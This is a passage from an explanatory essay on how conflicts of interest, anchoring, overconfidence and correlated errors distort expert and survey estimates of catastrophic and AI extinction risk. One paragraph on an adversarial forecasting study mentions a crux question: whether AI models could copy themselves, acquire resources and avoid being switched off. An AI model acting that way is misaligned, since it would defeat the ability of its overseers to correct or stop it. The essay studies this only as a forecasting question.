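Some advisers received a flat fee, while others earned more if their client did well or chose to reward them afterwards. The form of payment made no significant difference to their private estimates. Moore and colleagues concluded that answering to a client influenced the advisers more than money did. That may be true when a few dollars are at stake, but the experiment is weak evidence about the millions that some AI company staff hold in stock. It also had only about nine advisers for each combination of client and payment, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

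### Why sincere people stay biased

These results fit Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, in which people search their memory and the evidence selectively but believe only what they can justify. A plaintiff can find real arguments in the 27 pages for a large award. A reward for accuracy does little to improve a guess that someone already thinks is accurate. Listing the weaknesses of one's own case works better because it makes people look for evidence they would otherwise neglect. LA-602 similarly used assumptions that exaggerated the danger of igniting the air.

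Kunda also describes experiments in which people made fewer errors of judgement when they expected to have to justify their views to others, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence. If the same is true of experts, a safety panel should know before it starts work who will challenge its report.

Psychologists disagree about whether wishes cause all of this bias. Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias", because in other experiments the bias lasted after people had left the role and no longer had a reason to want their side to win. They may have formed a coherent story about the case and kept believing it. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, say that how to tell motivated reasoning from other causes of bias is still an open question.

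The cause of the bias would affect whom to trust as a judge. If wishes cause it, an AI researcher who leaves a company and sells her shares should become more impartial. If the cause is a story she formed while working there, she will still believe it in her next job, even if that job is assessing her old employer.

### Sponsored research

Companies pay for much of the research on their own products, and medical researchers have studied the effects of this most thoroughly. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* reviews 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The table gives the main results as ratios. A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 out of 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would.

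| Outcome | Sponsored studies relative to others | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Adequate blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

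The figure for harms is the closest to a judgement of risk, and it is also the least certain. Sponsored studies might report reassuring results on harms anywhere from a third less often to nearly three times as often as other studies. There is much better evidence that sponsorship makes a product look more effective than that it makes a product look safer.

Sloppy methods do not explain the difference in effectiveness. Sponsored studies were about as rigorous as others by the usual standards, and were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often, so some of the bias probably enters when researchers write up their findings. Careful readers can correct for that by checking the conclusions against the results.

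Other kinds of bias are harder to see in a finished paper. The University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) lists several ways a sponsor can influence a study, including how it frames the question, designs the study and chooses which results to report. Suppose a company tests its painkiller against a weak dose of a rival's. Honest researchers may measure the difference perfectly and still tell doctors little about which drug is better. Or suppose twenty teams test a useless drug, each with a 1 in 20 chance of seeing a benefit by luck. On average, one team will see a benefit, and if only that team's paper is published, the drug will look effective even though none of the researchers lied.

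A sponsor can also change the balance of published opinion in a field by choosing whom to fund. Suppose 100 geologists each write one paper about magma drilling, with 50 in favour and 50 against. A drilling firm then gives grants to 30 of those in favour, which lets each of them write three papers instead of one. The geologists now produce 160 papers, of which 110, or 69%, favour drilling. Opinion among them is still evenly split, and the firm has not asked any of them to change what they write.

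A more innocent explanation for some of the medical results is that companies pay for large trials of drugs they already have good reason to believe in. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports favourable results in 92% of trials that companies funded alone and 80% of those they funded with others. The companies may have had more influence over the trials they funded alone. They may also have looked for partners when they were less sure a product would work.

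### Funding and employment

Diels, Cunha and colleagues, in *Association of financial or professional conflict of interest to research outcomes*, tried to separate the effect of being funded by a company from the effect of working for one. They classified 94 papers on the health risks and nutritional value of genetically modified food. In 41 papers, at least one author worked for a company with an interest in the product, and all 41 were favourable. Of the 51 other papers that reached a clear conclusion, 39 (76%) were favourable.

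Company funding showed no such link. Five of the six papers with a funding conflict were favourable, compared with 29 of the 37 without one. Six papers are far too few to tell whether funding and employment differ in their effect on researchers. The comparison also excluded 49 papers that declared no source of funding. Most of them had an author from industry, whose employer presumably paid for the work, and 46 of the 49 were favourable.

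The 41 favourable papers could also all be correct. If the foods were harmless, an honest company scientist would find them harmless every time. A company might abandon a product with bad early results before anyone wrote a paper about it. The food papers tested different products, so a gap between their findings could reflect real differences between the products, whereas both sides in the lawsuit experiments judged the same case, so a systematic gap had to be bias.

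Another count of such papers suggests a smaller gap. *Conflict of Interests and Evidence Base for GM Crops Safety Research*, from ISAAA, a non-profit that publishes a biotechnology newsletter, reports that 25.8% of the papers had a conflict of interest and fewer than 5% of all papers had negative outcomes. Even if every negative outcome came from a paper without a known conflict, fewer than 7% of the papers in that group were negative. In the sample of Diels and colleagues, about 24% of the papers without an industry author were negative.

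### When a biased expert is still worth asking

Excluding everyone with a stake would also exclude much of the knowledge. In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), the economist Danielle Li measured this trade-off at the NIH, where committees of scientists score their colleagues' grant applications. She used almost 100,000 applications and treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had recently cited the applicant's work.

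Good scientists attract more citations, so Li had to separate applicants' closeness to reviewers from their quality. Each committee has permanent members and temporary ones, who are similarly qualified but have less influence. Li compared applicants cited by the same total number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. Each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as an increase in quality of a quarter of a standard deviation would.

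The same reviewers were also better at identifying good research in their own area. Li judged the quality of applications, including rejected ones, by counting citations to the papers that came out of them. She could match papers to rejected applications because applicants had often nearly finished the research before they applied. She estimates that treating applicants as if they had no connection to influential reviewers would lower the quality of the research that the NIH funds by 2% to 3%. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), cautiously says that the advantages of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias.

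Citations are an imperfect measure of quality here because they come largely from people in the same field, who may share the reviewers' tastes. The estimate also leaves out a harm that Li describes in an interview quoted in Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*. She says that researchers who expect reviewers to be biased against them may put less effort into their research and applications.

Li's mathematical model shows how much bias an adviser can have before a committee should stop listening. The committee wants to fund a project only if its expected quality is above U, the value of spending the money on something else. A reviewer in the same area gets an extra personal benefit, B, if the project receives funding, and therefore recommends it when

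expected quality > U − B

Suppose that quality runs from 0 to 100, with every value equally common, that the reviewer knows each project's quality exactly, and that U is 60. With a B of 5, the reviewer recommends everything above 55. The committee will fund a few projects that it shouldn't, but the recommended projects will average 77.5, so the advice is still well worth following. With a B of 50, the reviewer recommends everything above 10. Those projects average only 55, so the committee would do better to ignore the advice and spend its money elsewhere. The same is true for any B above 40, because the recommended projects then average less than 60.

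The NIH's reviewers judged other people's proposals, so their B was probably small. Scientists assessing the danger of their own experiments are more like applicants scoring their own applications. Li's result is a good reason to consult specialists from the same field who have no part in the project, but it doesn't show that the people running the project should decide.

### What disclosure does and does not fix

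Journals and governments often respond to conflicts of interest by asking people to disclose them. Disclosure at least helps readers see which claims to check, as it would have done for the 2020 statement on the origin of COVID-19 that Peter Daszak drafted. But disclosure is often incomplete. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* covers 192 trials that compared statins, which lower cholesterol, with other drugs. Only 20 of the 95 trials that declared industry funding explained the sponsor's role.

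Full disclosure wouldn't remove the bias. A reader who learns that an author owns shares in a company doesn't know how much the shares have biased the author's estimate, and the author probably doesn't know either. If the advisers in the company sale had honestly disclosed how biased they thought they were, in dollars, and a reader had corrected for it, nearly $7 million of the $8 million gap would have remained. Spamann's law students would have had no financial interest to disclose. A disclosure also doesn't reveal the studies that a sponsor chose not to fund or publish.

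Moore and colleagues object to harsher penalties for fraud on similar grounds. Penalties can deter people who know they are distorting the truth, but the advisers failed to correct their estimates even when they had a reason to.

### From lawsuits and drugs to catastrophes

The evidence from lawsuits and drug trials is a better guide to the direction of bias in catastrophic risk estimates than to its size, so it doesn't justify multiplying a physicist's estimate by 1.27. The business students worked from 27 pages of evidence and would soon learn from a judge's award how wrong they were. Scientists who assess a catastrophe that has never happened have less evidence to constrain them and may never learn the right answer. If Kunda is right, this gives them more room to believe what they want. They have also held their roles for years, though no experiment has tested how that affects their judgement.

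A modest bias could also grow when scientists estimate a risk by multiplying several guesses. Ron Fouchier, for example, adjusted his critics' figures in eight steps. In the earlier lawsuit experiments, Babcock and colleagues found that plaintiffs' guesses were almost twice as high as defendants'. If two sides differed by a factor of two at each of eight steps, always in the same direction, their results would differ by a factor of 2⁸, or 256. That is far smaller than the gap between Fouchier and his critics, but it would turn a risk of 1 in a million into about 1 in 4,000.

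Insiders have one reason to be accurate that a drug company's staff usually lack, since a global catastrophe would kill them too. But the advisers on both the buyers' and the sellers' sides were biased even when offered a bonus for accuracy. Someone whose job is to warn about a technology could therefore sincerely overestimate its dangers, just as its inventor might underestimate them.

The sponsorship studies concern drugs, medical devices and crops, and none measured how company money affects academics' judgements of AI risk. Surveys that compare AI researchers by employer can't fill this gap, because they count a professor whose laboratory depends on a company's grants as an academic. The matching estimates from company and university researchers in the AI Impacts survey could mean that company money had no effect, or that it lowered both groups' estimates. Researchers could investigate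 this by asking academics who pays for their research and computing power, then comparing the risk estimates of those who have company money with those of academics who don't. Asking the same people before and after they received a grant would be better still, because companies might prefer to fund academics who were already less worried.

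## How far to trust a survey of insiders

Correcting a survey for respondents' financial interests makes sense only if the respondents had a stable estimate before they took it. People who have never thought about the chance of human extinction will still give a number when asked, and the design of the survey form can change that number enormously.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates online and asked them to give their answers as percentages. Their median estimate was a 5% chance that humanity will go extinct by 2100, and a 2% chance that AI will cause it. The institute then asked them again, this time showing them about ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and having them answer in the form "1 in X". Their median fell to 1 in 15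 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed the results in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

These people were members of the public, not experts, but their first answer was 750,000 times their second, and they had learned nothing new about extinction in between. The examples probably pulled their answers down. When the institute removed the rarest ones, several people chose the rarest that was left. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list, just as "5%" may have meant "unlikely".

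Psychologists call this pull "anchoring". CCSP's *Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty* (2008) describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% among people who saw a 10 and 45% among those who saw a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

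There is some reason to think the percentages were too high. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* reviews evidence that people overestimate the probability of rare events. Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about the risk of AI causing extinction and put it at about 15%. But 1 in 30 million could also be wrong, since the examples could have pulled people's estimates down too far.

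When Karger spoke in 2024, the institute had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected it to have a smaller effect on experts because most experts in its studies had already formed a view.

However, the form of a question also affects AI researchers' answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked some questions about the year by which an event would have a given chance of happening, and others about the chance that it would happen by a given year. The two forms should have produced matching forecasts, but the forecasts differed on every topic. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) that such effects can move AI researchers' forecasts by ten to fifteen years.

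The median of 5% in AI Impacts' surveys barely changed between 2016 and 2023, but the question format didn't change much either. The public might also have said 5% every time. AI Impacts could test whether the format affects the answers by randomly asking half its respondents for percentages and half for odds, without examples. To learn which format is more accurate, Karger suggests testing both on risks with known rates, such as death by lightning.

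### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The public survey was a side project to a tournament in which the institute asked experts and superforecasters to argue about the same risks. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, who first made forecasts in private, then debated them online in teams. The institute paid prizes to people whose teammates found their explanations most useful.

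| Median estimate for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of people die within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Humanity goes extinct, from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| AI causes extinction, before the debate | 6% | 0.5% |
| AI causes extinction, after the debate | 3% | 0.38% |

During the debate, the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates on AI fell from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points. But the experts' estimate was still 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger put little weight even on that change, because news during those months might have caused it.

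Some of the debate was poor. In one kind of exchange, an expert cited Toby Ord's book on existential risk, and a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* blamed hastily written notes, slow replies and the lack of live conversation.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, when events could soon prove them wrong. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was. This fits Kunda's view that people believe what they want only as far as they can justify it. But someone who sincerely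 expects AI to develop normally for years and become dangerous only once it surpasses people would make the same forecasts.

Self-selection affected the experts' figures too. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. According to one commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The 3% figure therefore comes from a few dozen unusual specialists, and AI researchers in general might have answered differently. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, so their answers partly reflected a general sense of how fragile the world is.

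### How the early forecasts turned out

Before any results were available, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gave reasons to trust the superforecasters. Participants who gave lower estimates of catastrophic risk, as superforecasters tended to, were better at predicting what other participants would say. In another study, superforecasters had been better than academics at estimating the range within which the effects of development programmes would fall, though the 2023 paper acknowledged that there was little such evidence about track records.

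By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the two groups were almost equally accurate overall, and that both were far more accurate than the public. On AI, both groups gave low probabilities to what happened, and the superforecasters gave lower ones.

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
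|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On climate technology, the experts made larger errors than the superforecasters. A kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, when experts had expected $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, about twice the superforecasters' forecast and 60 times the actual amount.

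In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, so they were more accurate about AI, which advanced quickly, and less accurate about climate technology, which advanced slowly. Their better record on AI might therefore reflect optimism about technology as well as knowledge. Self-selection might explain this optimism, since people are more likely to enter a field they expect to succeed.

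The institute had hoped that participants' early accuracy would show whose estimates of extinction risk to trust, but it found no correlation between accuracy and those estimates. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the rest. The test was also weak, because the four AI results all reflect the same rapid progress and so provide less evidence than four independent results would.

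Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that always predicted no change. Such a rule does well when most of the questions concern rare events or slow trends. It would also predict "no catastrophe" every year and be right until one happened, so we can learn little about the danger from a good record of this kind.

### Two months of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller study, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree look together for evidence that would settle their disagreement. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Open Philanthropy funded the study, and its staff helped find the worried participants.

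The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was initially 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.1%. After eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Some of the worried participants who had lowered their estimates said they did so because of growing public attention to AI risk rather than the sceptics' arguments.

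Both groups could summarise each other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain the disagreement. Ignorance of near-term facts doesn't explain much of it either. The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best questions they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. On average, the participants expected the answer to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. The sceptics thought such a finding very unlikely, but said it would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%.

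The two groups disagreed much less about the long run. Both gave AI about a 90% chance of surpassing people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction or another very bad outcome within the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI would become dangerous, which a survey that asked only about 2100 would have missed.

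### Physicists' error bars

Survey respondents seldom say how uncertain they are, but physicists publish an error bar with nearly every measurement. Later, better measurements show whether the error bar was wide enough.

In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared older and newer measurements of physical constants such as the speed of light. They counted how often a new measurement fell more than 2.3 standard deviations from the old one, based on the uncertainty the earlier physicists had stated. This should happen about 2% of the time, but Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, report that it happened 10% to 40% of the time, depending on the set of measurements.

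*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) found the same problem in a much larger collection of 41,000 measurements. Two measurements of the same quantity should differ by more than five standard deviations in fewer than one case in a million. They did so in 7.8% of cases for physical constants and 2.4% of cases in particle physics. The causes included things nobody had thought to look for. At one of CERN's earlier colliders, physicists spent years measuring the mass of a particle before they discovered that electric current leaking from nearby railway lines was disturbing the machine.

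These physicists had little money at stake in the speed of light, so excluding people with financial interests would not have corrected their overconfidence. An error bar that is too narrow doesn't by itself push an estimate up or down, but when a risk is very small, extra uncertainty usually raises the average. Suppose a laboratory puts a risk at one in a million, but the true figure is equally likely to be a thousand times higher or a thousand times lower. The average of the two is about 1 in 2,000, because the higher figure adds far more than the lower one takes away. The formula for model error in the collider dispute gives large totals for a similar reason.

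Some experts are well calibrated. Hammitt and Shlyakhter cite weather forecasters, who make many similar forecasts and soon find out whether it rained. In one study, specialists in workplace safety also made reasonable estimates of average exposure to chemicals. Scientists who estimate the chance of extinction don't get the quick, repeated feedback that weather forecasters do. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly, partly because feedback is so slow.

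### Why a thousand answers are not a thousand pieces of evidence

AI researchers read many of the same papers, so they probably share some errors. Averaging their answers reduces only the errors they don't share, so even a modest overlap limits how much more accurate a large survey can be than a small one.

If the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, the average of n people's answers is only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

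n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

When ρ is 0, the formula gives n, and when ρ is 1, it gives 1. With a ρ of just 0.1, a hundred people are worth about nine independent judges. The 2,778 who replied to AI Impacts in 2023 would be worth about ten, and more replies could never raise that above ten. Nobody knows the value of ρ for AI researchers. Their wide disagreement doesn't show that it is zero, because people can differ a great deal and still be too high or too low on average.

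In the tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, so pooling cancelled many errors. But it could not correct the low expectations of AI that most participants shared.

Even measurements can depend on one another. Several measurements of the speed of light made between 1935 and 1941 agreed on a value about 17 kilometres per second too low, possibly because physicists stopped looking for errors once their results matched earlier ones. Bailey's collection also includes studies in which laboratories measured the same thing without knowing the expected answer. Their results differed by more than five standard deviations in 12% of cases, five times the rate in particle physics. Knowing the expected value may have made particle physicists' results more alike, though they may also be better at judging their errors.

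Similar caution applies when different methods agree. Sarma and colleagues observe that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for human-level AI, and they think this agreement strengthens the evidence. It does, but less than three independent findings would, because the people who use these methods follow the same news and read one another's forecasts.

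### Weighing an answer by who gives it

An insider's statement is stronger evidence when it goes against the insider's interest. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, shows how much stronger.

Suppose that before hearing from anyone, a villager thinks there is a 10% chance that a plan to drill into the magma chamber is dangerous. The drillers call a plan "safe" 95% of the time when it is safe and 60% of the time when it is dangerous. If they say "safe", the chance of danger is

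(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 7%

If they say "dangerous", it is

(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 47%

The drillers' reassurance hardly changes anything, because they would probably have given it anyway. Their alarm raises the risk almost fivefold.

Suppose the villager asks an institute whose budget depends on finding hazards. It has the opposite bias, calling 95% of dangerous plans "dangerous" but also 60% of safe ones.

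| Who speaks | Chance of danger after "safe" | Chance of danger after "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|
| Drillers | 7% | 47% |
| Hazard institute | 1.4% | 15% |

The institute's alarm is weak evidence, and its reassurance is strong. If the drillers say "safe" and the institute says "dangerous", as everyone would expect, the two statements cancel exactly and the villager is back at 10%. (This assumes that each side judges the plan independently.)

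The result depends heavily on how often insiders raise false alarms. If a driller who warns of disaster can expect fame, the drillers might call 20% of safe plans dangerous instead of 5%. Their warning would then raise the chance of danger only to 18%. If the drillers most willing to call a plan dangerous resign, those who remain will call plans safe more often, whether or not they are, and their reassurance will be even weaker evidence.

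This is harder to apply to AI companies because people disagree about whether warnings help or hurt them. The calculation also treats a whole field as one speaker. If ten drillers all said "safe" after judging independently, the estimated chance of danger would fall to about 0.1%, but if all ten relied on the same report, it would stay at 7%.

### Cooke's method, mixed panels and review teams

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to give more weight to experts who judge their own uncertainty well. Each expert first answers a set of questions from the field whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. For each question, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. Experts earn more weight if the truth falls inside their ranges about as often as it should, and if the ranges are narrow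 enough to be useful. Those who do badly may get no weight.

Suppose two drillers each answer twenty questions about gas pressures in past wells by giving a range. The true pressure falls inside the first driller's range 18 times and inside the second's only 8 times. Cooke's method would give almost all the weight to the first driller's estimate of the chance of an eruption, even if the second was more senior.

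In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies that had used the method. They set aside some of the test questions, calculated weights from the rest, and checked the combined answers on the questions they had held back. Weighting by performance beat a simple average in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combined calibration with precision. The advantage came from narrower ranges. The weighted answers were slightly less well calibrated than the simple average.

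The method at least makes experts state how confident they are. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that nobody can judge experts' confidence unless they state it explicitly and somebody compares it with what happens. But the method works only if skill on the test questions predicts skill on the real question. In the tournament, accuracy on early questions did not correlate with beliefs about extinction, so weighting participants by accuracy would probably have changed the estimate very little.

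Mixed panels protect against choosing the wrong group. In 2022 nobody could have known that experts would do better on AI and superforecasters on climate technology, and a panel with both would have reduced the error from picking the wrong group on either subject. On narrower subjects the two groups may also agree. In a discussion titled *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the institute's chief executive wrote that the two groups had been fairly close on how AI affects the risks of biological and cyber attacks. But where they are far apart, the median depends largely on how many of each the organisers invite. Both the tournament and the adversarial collaboration suggest that discussion won't remove the gap.

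A separate review team examines the argument behind an estimate, so it can find errors that everyone in a survey shares. Most of the evidence for such teams comes from individual cases. Adrian Kent found gaps in the safety arguments for colliders, and a National Research Council committee found unsupported assumptions behind the sharp drop in the estimated risk from a Kansas laboratory. The lawsuit experiment in which students listed the weaknesses in their own case also suggests that searching for flaws reduces bias. Nobody has run a trial comparing similar safety reports with and without a review team.

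A review team that gets credit for finding danger resembles the hazard institute, so its alarms need checking. But if it has full access and still finds nothing, that is more reassuring than another hundred insiders saying "safe". Sarma and colleagues recommend this kind of hostile scrutiny for influential AI forecasts, carried out by institutions independent of the companies whose future is being forecast. Such scrutiny requires an argument to examine, and most people who write "5%" on a survey have not supplied one.

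### What a survey can establish

A survey can disprove claims about what experts believe. AI Impacts' survey, for example, disproved the claim that only a fringe of AI researchers takes extinction seriously. About 6% of everyone invited gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing a disaster on that scale, even if everyone who ignored the survey is counted as unworried. A survey can also show whether a field is becoming more or less worried if the organisers keep the wording and sampling the same, although the results can also shift because different people reply. Follow-up questions can show what people disagree about, such as how soon AI will become dangerous.

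A survey can't show that the risk is 5%, because the respondents have no track record of judging such events, they may share a mistake, and some might give a completely different answer if asked in another format. It also can't settle how much risk is acceptable, since insiders have no special authority on that question.

A decision may not require a precise figure, though. Suppose a safeguard is worth its cost whenever the chance that AI causes extinction this century is above 1 in 1,000. The tournament's experts put that chance at 3% and its superforecasters at 0.38%. Either estimate would justify the safeguard, so a government would not have to decide which group to believe. The public's estimate of 1 in 30 million would not justify it, but their earlier answer of 2% would. For this decision, finding out whether experts' answers also fall sharply when the question format changes would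 be more useful than surveying another thousand experts.
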